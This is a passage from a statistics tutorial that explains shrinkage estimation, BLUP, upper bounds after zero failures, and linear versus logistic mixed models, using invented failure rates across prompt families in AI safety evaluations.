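| F | 10% | 10.0% |
| G | 18% | 14.8% |
| H | 40% | 27.9% |

If families differed more, σ²(F) would be larger, the factor would be closer to 1 and the estimates would stay closer to the observed rates. If they didn't differ at all, the factor would be 0 and every family would get the same estimate. This happens when families A to F are analysed together without the other families, and each gets an estimate of 3.7%.

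### Families of unequal size

The factor approaches 1 as V shrinks, so the estimate for a larger family stays closer to its observed rate. This table shows the estimate for a family with an observed rate of 40% and ten responses per prompt, with the other quantities unchanged.

| Prompts in the family | Standard error of its observed rate | Shrinkage factor | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.2 points | 0.23 | 17% |
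| 2 | 13.6 points | 0.37 | 21% |
| 5 | 8.6 points | 0.60 | 28% |
| 20 | 4.3 points | 0.86 | 36% |
| 50 | 2.7 points | 0.94 | 38% |

Extra responses to the same prompts raise the factor much less. With five prompts and 100 responses to each, it rises only from 0.60 to 0.63.

Unequal sample sizes can also change the ranking. *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) estimated rates of toxoplasmosis infection in 36 cities in El Salvador, relative to what each city's age distribution would predict. The city with the highest observed rate, 0.293 above expectation, had a standard error of 0.304, so its estimate shrank to 0.035 and it fell to twelfth place. The city with the second-highest rate, 0.214 above expectation, had a standard error of only 0.039, and its estimate shrank only to 0.192.

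Some shrinkage methods ignore group size. Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024) considered a classical one in *SureMap*, their study of how well AI systems perform for small demographic groups. It shrinks every group's estimate by the same proportion, and when samples were small it often did worse than giving all groups the overall average. Their own method weights each group by its precision, as the factor above does.

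Evaluators often make sample sizes unequal to save money. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes a procedure that stops repeating a prompt once the model's behavior on it looks consistent, and stops a whole task once its average is known precisely enough. The procedure uses partial pooling to estimate the task averages, partly because the prompts get very different numbers of responses.

### Stein's result and the baseball players

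The derivation above assumed that the families' true rates are draws from a population. In 1956 the statistician Charles Stein proved something stronger. If we estimate three or more Gaussian means at once, some shrinkage estimator has a lower expected total squared error than the observed means, whatever the true means are. They can be fixed numbers that nobody drew from anything. Stein and his student Willard James published a simple formula in 1961. When the estimates shrink toward their own average, it needs at least four groups, and its factor is

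1 − (N − 3)V/S,

where N is the number of groups and S is the sum of squared distances of the observed means from their average.

The result makes sense because sampling error leaves the observed means more spread out, on average, than the true means. Shrinking them toward each other corrects this, and S determines how much to shrink. If the true means are far apart, S is large and the formula hardly shrinks the observed means, so there is little risk of making the estimates worse.

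Statisticians were slow to use the method. John Tukey said at a 1972 meeting that the savings would not exceed 10% in practice. Efron and Morris answered with data on 18 major league baseball players. They used each player's batting average over his first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season to predict his average over the rest of the season, which for most players meant several hundred more at-bats. They first transformed the averages so that all had roughly the same sampling variance, then shrank them toward the common mean with a factor of 0.21.

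The total squared prediction error was 17.56 for the observed averages and 5.01 for the shrunken ones. Shrinkage gave the better prediction for 15 of the 18 players. One of the three exceptions was Roberto Clemente, whom Efron and Morris had included because he was an unusually good hitter. His observed average was .400 and his shrunken estimate was .290. He hit .346 for the rest of the season, so the two predictions were off by about the same amount.

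For the eight prompt families, the James–Stein factor is 1 − 5 × 0.0074/0.128 = 0.71 instead of 0.60. Family H's estimate would be 31% and family A's 3%. The formula shrinks less because it allows for the noise in S when there are few groups. Both factors are defensible, and the difference between 28% and 31% means little.

The same noise belongs in the standard errors. If we knew σ²(F) exactly, each partially pooled estimate would have a standard error of √0.0044, or 6.6 points. Bradley Efron's textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* gives a correction for not knowing it, which grows with the distance that an estimate has moved. Applied roughly to the running example, it raises the standard error to about 7 points for family A and about 10 for family H. (Two standard errors below family A's 4% is a negative failure rate, which is a fault of the Gaussian model.)

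Stein's guarantee covers only the total squared error. In a simulation from the same chapter, nine of the ten true means were between −0.81 and 1.89, and the tenth was 4. Shrinkage lowered the total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13 and improved the estimates of all nine ordinary means, but it raised the outlier's average squared error from 1.08 to 2.04.

### Best linear unbiased prediction

Animal breeders had been using essentially the same estimates for years. They judge a dairy bull by his daughters' milk production, and some bulls have many more daughters than others. Around 1950 Charles Henderson worked out how to estimate the bulls' merits as random effects, together with fixed effects for the herds. The method was later called best linear unbiased prediction, or BLUP.

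Robinson (1991), in *That BLUP is a Good Thing*, explains the name. The estimates are linear because they are weighted sums of the data, and best because no other linear unbiased estimates have a lower mean squared error. "Prediction" is a convention for random effects. Henderson's equations are the ordinary least-squares equations with one addition, the inverse of the random effects' variance. For a single family with effect F and a known μ, they reduce to

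(1/V + 1/σ²(F)) × F = (1/V) × (y − μ).

Solving for F gives the shrinkage factor again. If σ²(F) is very large, the added term vanishes and we are back to no pooling.

Robinson gives a small example with nine milk records. Three bulls have daughters that each yield 110, and a fourth bull's daughters, in the same herds, each yield 100. Least squares estimates that all three bulls are exactly 10 units above the fourth. BLUP uses the assumption that bulls differ much less than cows do, and estimates that the three are only about 2 units above him. It ranks one of the three slightly higher than the other two because he has two recorded daughters and they have one each.

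BLUP does not need Gaussian data. Robinson lists four derivations, and two of them use only means and variances, as the one at the start of this section does. So the factor of 0.60 is still the best linear weight for failure rates, which are far from Gaussian, as long as the variances are right. If the effects and residuals were Gaussian, no nonlinear estimate could do better, but with yes-or-no data one often can.

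The variances are the weak point of this calculation, which gives every family the same V. Family H's five prompts scatter so widely that V estimated from them alone would be 0.037, five times the common value, while family A's would be zero. With these separate values, H's estimated failure rate would drop to 17% and A's would stay at exactly 0%, which is hard to believe. Khodak and colleagues also use one shared within-group variance. They call this a strong assumption, but it keeps a group from appearing perfectly measured just because it is tiny or its results happen to agree.

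BLUP is "unbiased" in the sense that its errors average to zero over the whole population, but it is biased for any particular person who is far from the mean. In another of Robinson's examples, true IQ has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and a test measures it with a standard error of 10. The best estimate for a person who scores 130 is 120.8. With a more precise test, with a standard error of 5, it is 127. In both cases, the estimates for people whose true IQ is 130 are too low on average.

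### Exchangeability

Stein's theorem holds even for unrelated means, and Robinson thinks this has encouraged statisticians to combine problems they should keep apart. He agrees with a critic who saw no reason why estimates for Brazilian butterflies, ball bearings from Birmingham and Belgian sprouts should affect one another. Combining them would reduce the total error, but nobody has a use for that total. Robinson's condition for combining problems is that the quantities can be regarded as exchangeable, that is, as coming from one distribution.

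*Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues, 2026) gives a practical version of the exchangeability condition for subgroups of patients in drug trials. Before anyone sees the data, the subgroups' labels should carry no information about which effects will be large. Exchangeable groups can still turn out to be very different.

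A safety evaluation can easily break this condition. Suppose that families A to G are plain harmful requests, and that the evaluators wrapped every prompt in family H in a jailbreak that had already worked on similar models. They would have expected H to have the highest failure rate before running anything. Suppose they then add a ninth family with the same jailbreak but only one prompt, and the model fails all ten times. With the variance components from before, the factor for a single prompt is 0.23, so the new family's estimate is 10% + 0.23 × 90%, or about 31%. The formula pulls the estimate well below the observed 100% because the model usually refuses plain requests, even though the evaluators know that the jailbreak works.

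Even without such prior knowledge, the choice of which families to analyze together affects each family's estimate. Family G's estimate is 15% when the analysis includes all eight families. Without family H, the overall average drops to 5.7%, the factor drops to 0.25, and G's estimate drops to 9%, although G's own data are unchanged.

### Shrinkage and the most dangerous family

Evaluators usually look at families to find the ones with high failure rates, and partial pooling lowers the estimates for those families. If a developer required further training for any family with an estimated failure rate above 30%, Family H would need it based on its observed rate of 40% but not based on its pooled estimate of 28%.

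H's observed rate could be higher than its true rate by chance, so a family whose true rate is 40% is a better test of the rule. For a family with five prompts, a pooled estimate above 30% requires an observed rate of almost 44%. If sampling errors are Gaussian with a standard error of 8.6 points, a five-prompt family with a true rate of 40% would receive no further training 66% of the time. If the rule used observed rates instead, this would happen only 12% of the time.

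A defender of shrinkage would reply that the evaluator knows only which families have an observed rate of 40%, not which have a true rate of 40%. If the model is right, families with an observed rate of 40% have true rates that average 28%. Observed rates also raise more false alarms. A family with a true rate of 20% exceeds the limit 12% of the time on its observed rate, but less than 1% of the time on its pooled estimate. Both calculations are correct. The choice between them depends on how harmful a missed hazard is compared with a false alarm, and squared error ignores that difference because it treats overestimates and underestimates alike.

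When all families are the same size, shrinkage leaves their order unchanged, and the developer could restore the stricter rule by lowering its limit from 30% to 22%. The objection is harder to answer for small families, because a new kind of attack often enters an evaluation with one or two prompts, and the method shrinks the estimates for the smallest families most.

If evaluators expect failure rates to differ by harm category or attack type, they can add these as predictors in the model, so that each family's estimate shrinks toward the average for similar families. Efron's chapter illustrates this with kidney function, which declines with age, so a 55-year-old's estimate should shrink toward the typical value at 55 rather than the average over all ages. Khodak and colleagues extend this to overlapping attributes, with separate variances for the effects of, say, sex, age and their combination.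 In a safety test, the attributes could be harm category and jailbreak type.

In the running data, suppose G and H belong to a harm category that the evaluators had marked as high-risk before the test. The category averages are 29% for G and H and 3.7% for the other six families. The remaining differences between families within a category are smaller than chance would produce, so the estimated family component is zero and every family gets its category's average. Adding harm category as a predictor barely changes H's estimate, from 28% to 29%, but nearly doubles G's, from 15% to 29%. It separates the high-risk category from the rest but removes the difference between G and H. The category must be based on what the evaluators knew before the test, because grouping the two worst families afterward would only repeat the result.

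A stricter version analyzes the categories separately. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) pools a model's results across the subdomains of one domain but keeps the domains independent. This prevents safe domains from lowering the estimated failure rate of a dangerous one, but it leaves fewer groups in each domain for estimating the spread between them. When G and H are analyzed on their own, the estimated family component is again zero. Evaluators can use the data to help choose whether to pool. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial with five tasks, fitted some models with independent task effects and others with partially pooled ones, then selected a pooled model because it best predicted left-out observations.

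**Limits on shrinkage.** Efron and Morris also proposed a compromise: shrink as usual, but never move an estimate more than a fixed number of standard errors. With a limit of one standard error, Clemente's estimate is .334, close to the .346 he went on to hit. According to Efron's chapter, the limit gives up about 10% of the overall gain from shrinkage. The same limit would stop family H's estimate at 31% and not change the other seven.

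Wolbers and colleagues get a similar effect from the assumed distribution of the group effects. A Gaussian distribution makes extreme groups very unlikely, so it shrinks them strongly. The regularized horseshoe has a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails, so it shrinks most groups strongly but lets a few keep large effects if the data support them. In their simulated trials, shrinkage methods also identified a subgroup in which the treatment did not work better than separate estimates did. This is fairly direct evidence that shrinkage need not hide the bad group, although a drug trial's subgroups contain far more independent observations than five prompts.

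The easiest way to keep the estimates from obscuring the data is to print the raw counts next to them. For example, a report could say "Family H: 20 failures in 50 responses, 17 of them from two of its five prompts; estimated rate for similar prompts, 28%." Wolbers and colleagues make a similar recommendation for drug trials, where they want the standard charts of subgroup results to routinely include shrunken estimates.

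The counts also show which individual prompts produce reproducible failures, which an estimate of a family's rate cannot show. The model failed all ten times on the first prompt of family H, and a developer can act on that without any statistics, whatever the average over similar prompts may be. However, readers may look only at the raw 40% and overreact to luck, particularly when a report lists hundreds of small families.

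An evaluator who cares more about dangerous prompt families might give their squared errors more weight, but this changes the estimates only when a constraint, such as a fixed total, ties them together. *Bayesian Benchmarking with Applications to Small Area Estimation* (Datta, Ghosh and colleagues, 2009) shows this algebraically, using a loss with a separate weight for each area. Without such a constraint, each family's error is smallest at the same estimate, whatever its weight.

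The loss function has to penalize a missed hazard more than a false alarm. Suppose the losses are 4 and 1, and that a family is hazardous if its true failure rate exceeds 15%. If p is the probability that a family is hazardous, the expected loss is 4p for leaving it alone and 1 − p for flagging it, so the evaluators should flag it whenever p is above 0.2. Under the Gaussian model, each family's true rate is distributed around its pooled estimate with a standard deviation of 6.6 points. This gives a p of 0.97 for family H, 0.49 for G, 0.23 for F and 0.13 for E, so the evaluators should flag H, G and F. If the two losses were equal, they would flag only H. Family F is flagged even though its estimate is just 10%, because there is still a 23% chance that its true rate exceeds 15%.

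Lin, Louis and colleagues (2006), in *Loss Function Based Ranking in Two-Stage, Hierarchical Models*, study this approach for comparing hospitals, teachers and genes. Their loss functions can penalize missing a truly extreme unit differently from flagging one that isn't extreme. Ranking units by their probability of exceeding a cut-off is optimal for several of these losses. Ranking by observed rates tends to put the units with the noisiest data at both ends of the list. Lin and colleagues also warn that even the best ranking can be poor when the data are weak, and they want every ranking published with a measure of its reliability.

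Of these replies, the asymmetric loss seems to answer the objection most directly, because it leaves the estimates unchanged and applies caution only when making the decision. However, someone has to state how much worse a missed hazard is than a false alarm.

### The worst family and counts above a threshold

The pooled estimates as a group understate how much the families' true failure rates differ, even if each one is the best available for its own family. Jaffe, Ignatiadis and Sen (2025), in *Constrained Denoising, Empirical Bayes, and Optimal Transport*, derive this from the law of total variance. The variance of the pooled estimates equals the variance of the true rates minus the average variance that remains in our uncertainty about each one. In the running example, this is 0.0109 − 0.0044 = 0.0065. The observed rates have a standard deviation of 13.5 percentage points, the true rates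 an estimated 10.4 and the pooled estimates 8.1.

In 1940, the astronomer Arthur Eddington complained that colleagues were correcting noisy measurements of stars with one of his formulas and then treating the spread of the corrected values as the true spread. He pointed out that the spread of the corrected values is too narrow by as much as the spread of the raw values is too wide. The three standard deviations above fit this pattern, since each is about 1.3 times the next.

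Jaffe and colleagues use an experiment on marketing emails to show how pooled estimates can mislead a reader. The pooled estimates suggest that the email increased website visits in almost every customer segment, but a direct estimate of the distribution of true effects suggests that it reduced visits in a sizable fraction of segments. Pooling had moved those segments' estimates across zero toward the positive average.

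Safety evaluators would make the same mistake if they counted the families whose estimated rates exceed a limit. With a limit of 15%, families G and H have observed rates above it, but only H has a pooled estimate above it, since G has shrunk to 14.8%. Neither count uses the uncertainty about the other families. The right way to estimate the number is to add up each family's probability of exceeding 15%, which gives an expected count of 2.1. Frey and Cressie (2003), in *Some results on constrained Bayes estimators*, make the general point that plugging pooled estimates into a nonlinear summary usually gives a biased answer. Counts above a limit and maximums are both nonlinear.

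The pooled estimate for the family that looks worst is right on average, even though we picked that family because of its high rate. But the highest pooled estimate understates, on average, the highest true rate in the set, which may belong to a different family. If eight true rates come from a Gaussian distribution with the estimated mean and spread, the highest true rate averages 25%, the highest observed rate 29%, and the highest pooled estimate 21%. A developer who wants to say "no family fails more than x% of the time" needs the highest true rate, so the highest pooled estimate would usually be too low for x. The understatement is smaller when one family stands out as clearly as H does.

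Thomas Louis proposed a remedy in 1984, and Malay Ghosh generalized it in 1992. As Datta and colleagues explain, it stretches the pooled estimates away from their average until their spread matches the estimated spread of the true values. In the running example, the stretch factor is 10.4/8.1, or 1.29. This is the same as multiplying each raw estimate's distance from the average by 0.77, the square root of 0.60, instead of by 0.60.

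| | Observed | Partially pooled | Stretched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family H | 40% | 28% | 33% |
| Family G | 18% | 15% | 16% |
| Family A | 0% | 4% | 2% |
| Standard deviation of the eight rates | 13.5 points | 8.1 points | 10.4 points |
| Families above 15% | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The stretched estimates are slightly less accurate for individual families. Jaffe and colleagues prove that the stretched estimates' expected squared error is at most twice that of the best estimates and never more than that of the observed rates. Here the increase is much smaller than that limit allows, with the typical error rising from 6.6 points to 7.0, compared with 8.6 for the observed rates.

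Shen and Louis (1998), in *Triple‐goal estimates in two‐stage hierarchical models*, aim for accurate estimates for the individual groups, a good ranking and a good histogram of the true values. They state that no single set of estimates can be best at all three. Their method gives priority to the histogram and the ranking. It averages the groups' probability distributions to estimate the histogram, then takes evenly spaced percentiles from it, one per group, and assigns them in order of the groups' expected ranks. For the eight families this gives 28% for H and 18% for G. The lowest value is about −3%, because the Gaussian distributions for the safest families extend below zero. Lockwood's *triple_goal*, a function for the statistical language R, returns pooled, stretched and triple-goal estimates side by side, so evaluators don't have to commit to one set.

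## Where Gaussian assumptions fail for yes-or-no harm outcomes

The value of −3% for the safest family comes from the Gaussian assumption, which lets a failure rate be any number. A real failure rate lies between 0% and 100%, and a single response can only be scored 0 or 1. The mismatch matters little when failure rates are near 50%, but most safety failure rates are much closer to zero.

### Impossible failure rates

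The partially pooled estimate of Family A's failure rate is 4.0%, with a standard error of 6.6 points and a 95% interval from −9% to 17%. The linear mixed model assigns a 27% probability to a negative failure rate for this family.

The fitted population has the same problem. Family failure rates have a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 10.4 points, so under the Gaussian model 17% of families would have a negative rate. Prompt failure rates have a standard deviation of 20.7 points around the overall mean, so 31% of prompts would have a negative rate.

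Cutting off the negative part of the distribution to repair this also changes the estimates. Family A never failed, yet its estimate rises from 4.0% to 5.1% if we set all negative values to zero, and to 7.0% if we discard them and rescale the rest. The estimate rises because the impossible negative values no longer offset high values on the other side of the mean.

Estimating each family separately doesn't avoid the problem. The usual interval for an observed rate y from N independent responses is y ± 1.96√(y(1 − y)/N). With 50 responses, its lower end is negative when the observed rate is above zero but below about 7%, as it is for families C, D and E. For families A and B, the estimated variance is zero, so the interval has no width, which would imply certainty that the model never fails. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows both faults in results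 from a real benchmark of 20 tool-use questions.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend simple Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an approximation designed for yes-or-no data. For family A, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 7%, but this assumes that all 50 responses are independent. When they simulated clustered questions, only the intervals from a Bayesian model that included clusters contained the true value as often as they should at every sample size. That model had an advantage because it used the same assumptions as the simulation.

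### Variance that depends on the failure rate

The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is p(1 − p), so a prompt's failure rate, p, determines its variance across seeds. Laurencelle and Cousineau point out that groups with different proportions necessarily have different variances. The linear mixed model, however, gives every prompt the same residual variance, 0.0494. This is about right for a prompt that fails 5% of the time. But a prompt that fails half the time has a variance of 0.25, about five times the model's value, and one that fails 1% of the time has a variance of 0.0099, about a fifth of it.

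In the invented data, no prompt's observed variance is close to the common value. It is zero for the 28 of 40 prompts whose ten responses were all the same, and between 0.10 and 0.27 for the other 12. In *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects*, Humphrey and Swingley (2018) consider a normal approximation "particularly unsuitable" for data like these, in which many proportions are at or near 0 or 1.

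The common variance makes the standard errors too large for safe families and too small for dangerous ones. The earlier comparison of decision rules, in which a developer retrains the model on any family with an estimated rate above 30%, gave every five-prompt family a standard error of 8.6 points. A family whose prompts scatter like those in family H has a standard error of about 19 points. If its true rate is 40%, the rule based on observed rates misses it 30% of the time instead of 12%, while the rule based on pooled estimates misses it 57% of the time instead of 66%. Pooling still misses more often, but the gap shrinks from 54 points to 27.

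Trying to correct this by giving each family its own estimated variance produces worse estimates. It pulls family H's estimate down to 17% instead of 28% and leaves family A at exactly 0%. This happens because the variance of a yes-or-no outcome depends on its mean. When failures are rare, a family that happens to produce few of them appears to be precisely measured and gets a high weight, while a family that happens to produce many appears noisy and gets a low weight.

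The same thing happens to the overall average, which falls from 10% to 5.7% if we weight each family by its precision, using the separate variances and the between-family variance of 0.0109. The lower average in turn reduces family H's estimate to about 14%. Medical researchers have a related problem when they combine small studies. According to *Arcsine‐based transformations for meta‐analysis of proportions*, a study's event count determines both its estimated log-odds and the variance that sets its weight, and the resulting correlation can cause substantial bias.

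### Comparing models that fail at different rates

The link between mean and variance also limits the variance components. If the overall failure rate is p, the components must add up to about p(1 − p). The total is 0.09 for a model that fails 10% of the time and 0.0099 for one that fails 1% of the time. The safer model therefore almost always has smaller components, even if its failures follow the same pattern.

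If a second model fails exactly a tenth as often as the first on every prompt, family H still fails four times as often as the average family, and the same prompts are still the worst. Dividing every rate by 10 divides the variances between families and between prompts by 100, but the total variance falls by a factor of only about nine.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Overall failure rate | 10% | 1% |
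| Family component | 0.0109 | 0.00011 |
| Prompt component | 0.0319 | 0.00032 |
| Seed component | 0.0494 | 0.0095 |
| Share of variance due to families | 12% | 1% |
| Share of variance due to prompts | 35% | 3% |
| Share of variance due to seeds | 54% | 96% |

An evaluator who compared these components, even as shares, might conclude that the second model's failures are mostly random and have little to do with the prompt. The pattern shows up only when the standard deviation of the family rates is compared with the average rate. In both models, the two are about equal.

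An evaluator planning a study may get the design effect badly wrong by taking the intraclass correlation from a pilot on a weak model and applying it to a much safer one. Two responses to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.46 in the weak model and 0.04 in the safer one.

### What zero failures can show

Family A had no failures in 50 responses. If its true failure rate were p and all responses were independent, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)⁵⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

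p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 5.8%.

For n responses, the bound is roughly 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who read reports of operations without complications. They limited it to samples of more than 30.

The calculation depends on independence, which holds for repeated responses to one prompt. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, use it in that setting, with a two-sided version that gives slightly higher bounds. The result applies only to that prompt and those sampling settings. In their example, a model produced no harmful responses to a prompt at a temperature of 0.7 and four at a temperature of 1.0. (Temperature controls how random the choice of each word is.)

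Family A's 50 responses come from only five prompts. Suppose that every prompt in the family's population either always fails or never fails. Ten responses to a prompt then reveal no more than one, and the evaluators have five independent observations instead of 50. The bound becomes

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) = 45%.

The same 50 harmless responses can support an upper bound of 6% or 45%, depending on how alike the responses to one prompt are. The right bound is probably somewhere in between. Within a family, responses to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.39, which gives a design effect of 4.5, an effective sample size of 11 and a bound of about 24%. This estimate is rough because the correlation comes mostly from families G and H and may not apply to a family as safe as A.

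More responses to the same five prompts would not lower the 45% bound. The evaluators would need 59 prompts without a failure to bring it below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%.

Estimates for individual prompts are even less certain. A prompt with no failures in ten responses could still have a failure rate of up to 26%, and 27 of the 40 prompts are in this position. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) used only three responses per prompt in one phase, and for several models a large majority of prompts had no observed failures. Three independent responses without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%. These responses were probably far from independent draws of ordinary behavior, since the researchers set the temperature to zero, which makes repeats nearly identical. The paper rightly warns that such results don't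 establish reliability under sustained use.

Treating an upper bound as an estimate can distort comparisons between families. If a developer used the 45% bound as family A's failure rate but observed rates for the other families, A would look more dangerous than family H, whose observed rate is 40%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns against this kind of caution, because upper bounds can backfire when used in later decisions.

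A Bayesian analysis can give an estimate as well as a bound, but it needs a prior distribution, which describes what the evaluators believed before the test. After zero failures, the estimate depends heavily on the prior. If family A's 50 responses were independent, a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely would give an estimate of 1.9%. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice meant to add little information, would give 1.0%. Because such priors give different estimates, the same paper recommends using real prior information where it exists. Partial pooling does this by using the other families' results. This is sound for family A, but a Gaussian distribution describes those results poorly.

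### A linear model of failure fractions

Linear mixed models still appear in work on language models, such as *Too long; didn't solve* (Cabrera, Saxton-Knight and D'Arcy, 2026), which tested whether longer mathematics problems are harder for these models. Experts wrote 607 problems designed to make leading models fail, and five models each attempted every problem five times. A failure is a wrong answer, but the data have the same form as repeated safety tests. The outcome for each problem and model is the fraction of the five attempts that failed, so it can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1.

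The researchers fitted these fractions with a straight line for each model:

failure fraction = intercept + slope × L, where L = log(1 + number of words in the problem).

The intercepts and slopes vary between models as Gaussian random effects. The estimated variance of the intercepts is 0.281, which is impossible for real failure fractions. They lie between 0 and 1, so their variance can be at most 0.25, which occurs when half are 0 and half are 1.

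The explanation is that the intercept is the predicted failure fraction at L = 0, which means a problem with no words. No such problem exists, so the lines have to extend far beyond the data to reach it, and nothing in a linear model keeps them between 0 and 1. Models with low intercepts also have steep slopes, so the lines are far apart at zero words and much closer together at ordinary lengths. From the published estimates, the variance between models at length L is

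0.281 − 0.084L + 0.006L².

For a problem of 100 words, L is 4.6 and the variance is about 0.02. This estimate is imprecise because the published figures are rounded, but it is close to the variance of 0.026 across the five models' average failure rates, which range from 42% for GPT 5 to 86% for GPT 4.1.

Cabrera and colleagues interpret the 0.281 as a sign of substantial baseline differences between models. The differences are real, but at ordinary lengths their variance is only about a tenth of that figure. Subtracting the average value of L before fitting would have avoided this confusion by making the intercept describe a typical problem. A logistic model with an intercept at zero words would have needed the same correction, but readers would not have seen an impossible number that revealed the problem.

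The slopes have the opposite problem. The paper describes their variance of 0.006 as very small and concludes that the models are about equally sensitive to length. But the standard deviation is 0.077, about two-thirds of the average slope of 0.118. Making a problem ten times as long raises the predicted failure rate by an average of 27 percentage points, with a standard deviation between models of 18 points. That is substantial variation, although five models are too few to estimate it well.

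Cabrera and colleagues knew about the link between mean and variance. In a separate analysis of how much the models disagree about each problem, they divided the variance by its maximum, μ(1 − μ), where μ is the problem's average failure rate. They had to leave out 90 problems on which every model always failed or every model always succeeded, and they call the results exploratory. They say future work should model the number of failures directly with a hierarchical binomial model.

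### When a linear model is good enough

A linear model is still sound in some respects. In balanced data like the invented evaluation, its estimate of the overall rate is the share of failures, 10%, whatever the distribution of the effects. The shrinkage factor doesn't depend on a Gaussian distribution either. The linear model can also handle a family that never fails, whereas ordinary logistic regression cannot give such a family a finite estimate.

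Battey, Cox and Jackson make a similar case for regression with predictors in *On the Linear in Probability Model for Binary Data*. If the probabilities are linear in the predictors, least squares gives unbiased estimates, and only the standard errors need correcting for the unequal variances. In their study of college enrollment among 9,043 young Americans, around 400 people had fitted values outside the range 0 to 1, which was close to the number expected from estimation error alone. They recommend counting such values routinely, and suggest that a large number may mean the logit scale would be more appropriate.

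von Hippel (2015), in *Linear vs. Logistic Probability Models*, offers a rule of thumb. Between probabilities of 20% and 80% the log-odds are almost a straight-line function of the probability, so linear and logistic models fit about equally well. The variance p(1 − p) also changes little in this range, from 0.16 to 0.25. Closer to zero the two scales separate. Going from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 to the log-odds, while going from 1% to 2% adds 0.70.

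By this rule, a linear model would suit many tests of models that fail often but few tests of well-protected ones. Seven of the eight invented families have observed rates below 20%. Von Hippel once modeled bank fraud, where the probabilities ran from one in a million to 20%, and says the linear model "just isn't viable" there. Many safety failure rates are in the same range.

*Logistic or linear?* (Gomila, 2021) argues that psychologists should generally use linear regression to estimate the effects of experimental treatments on yes-or-no outcomes. Gomila proves that the estimates are unbiased and supports this with simulations and data on 24,191 students from 56 middle schools. The coefficients are also easy to interpret because they are differences in probability.

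This argument applies to a safety experiment in which evaluators add a new safety instruction to a random half of the prompts to estimate how much it lowers the average failure rate. If the rate is 10% without the instruction and 6% with it, the effect is a drop of 4 percentage points, which can be calculated without log-odds. Clustering still affects the standard error, but the estimate doesn't depend on a Gaussian distribution.

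The argument is weaker when the analysis includes other predictors. Chen, Martin and Wooldridge (2025), in *Another Look at the Linear Probability Model and Nonlinear Index Models*, show that a linear model is exact when its only predictors are labels for separate groups, such as prompt families, and that it recovers average effects when the predictors have a joint Gaussian distribution. There seems to be no general guarantee beyond such special cases. When they reanalyzed mortgage application data, a linear model gave a notably smaller effect of being white on approval than three nonlinear models, which agreed closely with one another. In their simulations, the share of fitted values between 0 and 1 did not reliably indicate how good the linear estimates were.

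Jaeger (2008), in *Categorical data analysis*, warned language researchers that analysis of variance on proportions can produce spurious results, even after the standard arcsine-square-root transformation meant to even out the variances. He recommended logistic mixed models instead. A reader's letter in *A psychology researcher asks* (2011) called this paper the main reason for the field's shift toward those models.

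A linear analysis of yes-or-no outcomes can produce misleading interactions. Suppose a jailbreak multiplies the odds of failure by four for every prompt. A prompt that failed 2% of the time now fails 7.5% of the time, and one that failed 30% of the time now fails 63% of the time. The increases are 5.5 and 33 points, so a linear analysis finds a strong interaction between the jailbreak and the type of prompt. A logistic analysis finds none, because the effect on the odds is the same. The linear result could mislead a researcher who wants to know whether the jailbreak works by a different mechanism on the two prompts, though a developer needs those differences in points to see where the jailbreak causes the most additional harm.

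For significance tests, the evidence favors linear methods more than Jaeger's warning suggests. *Linear versus logistic regression* reports nearly identical results from the two kinds of test and concludes that unequal variances matter little in practice. *A comparison of methods for the analysis of binomial proportion data*, by Ferrari and Comelli, found that a linear approximation can still test hypotheses reliably in clustered yes-or-no data. In the simulations in *Type I error rates for ANOVA, GLM, and GLMM for binary outcomes* (Wang, Tymchyk and Singmann, 2023), analysis of variance generally had better false-positive rates than logistic models. How well the logistic models performed depended heavily on how the researchers generated the data, and with one observation per person, logistic mixed models produced more false positives as the overall rate approached 0 or 1.

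None of these results concerns the failure rate of a particular family. The statistician Andrew Gelman distinguishes average effects from individual predictions in *Linear or logistic regression with binary outcomes* (2020), a blog post about a paper by Gomila. He thinks linear regression may work well for an average effect in well-behaved data, but that the right distribution becomes important for individual predictions, and that logistic regression makes better use of sparse data. He suggests fitting both, converting the logistic results into average differences in probability, and looking more closely at the data if the two disagree.

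Evaluators who use partial pooling want predictions for individual families from sparse data, such as an interval for family A that stays above zero, a probability that family F's failure rate exceeds 15%, and a plausible range for an untested family. All of these depend on the shape of the distribution near zero, where the Gaussian model is least accurate.

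## Logistic mixed models and how to read their results

A logistic mixed model has the same random effects as a linear mixed model but adds them on the log-odds scale. The logistic function converts any log-odds value to a probability between 0 and 1, so the model never produces an impossible failure rate. Its estimates are harder to compute than a linear model's, and readers can misinterpret them more easily.

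### The model on the log-odds scale

Each prompt has a failure rate p, and each response to it fails with probability p. (Statisticians call such a yes-or-no draw a Bernoulli outcome.) The random effects act on the logit of p:

log(p/(1 − p)) = μ + F + P

Here μ is the mean log-odds, F is the family's deviation from it, and P is the prompt's deviation from its family. F and P are Gaussian, each with its own standard deviation. The formula has no residual term because p determines the variance between seeds, which is p(1 − p).

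In lme4, you can fit this model with `glmer(y ~ 1 + (1 | family) + (1 | family:prompt), family = binomial)`, where the last `family` sets the type of distribution and the others refer to the grouping variable. The UK AI Security Institute's HiBayES package and the NIST report on statistical models both build on regressions of this kind.

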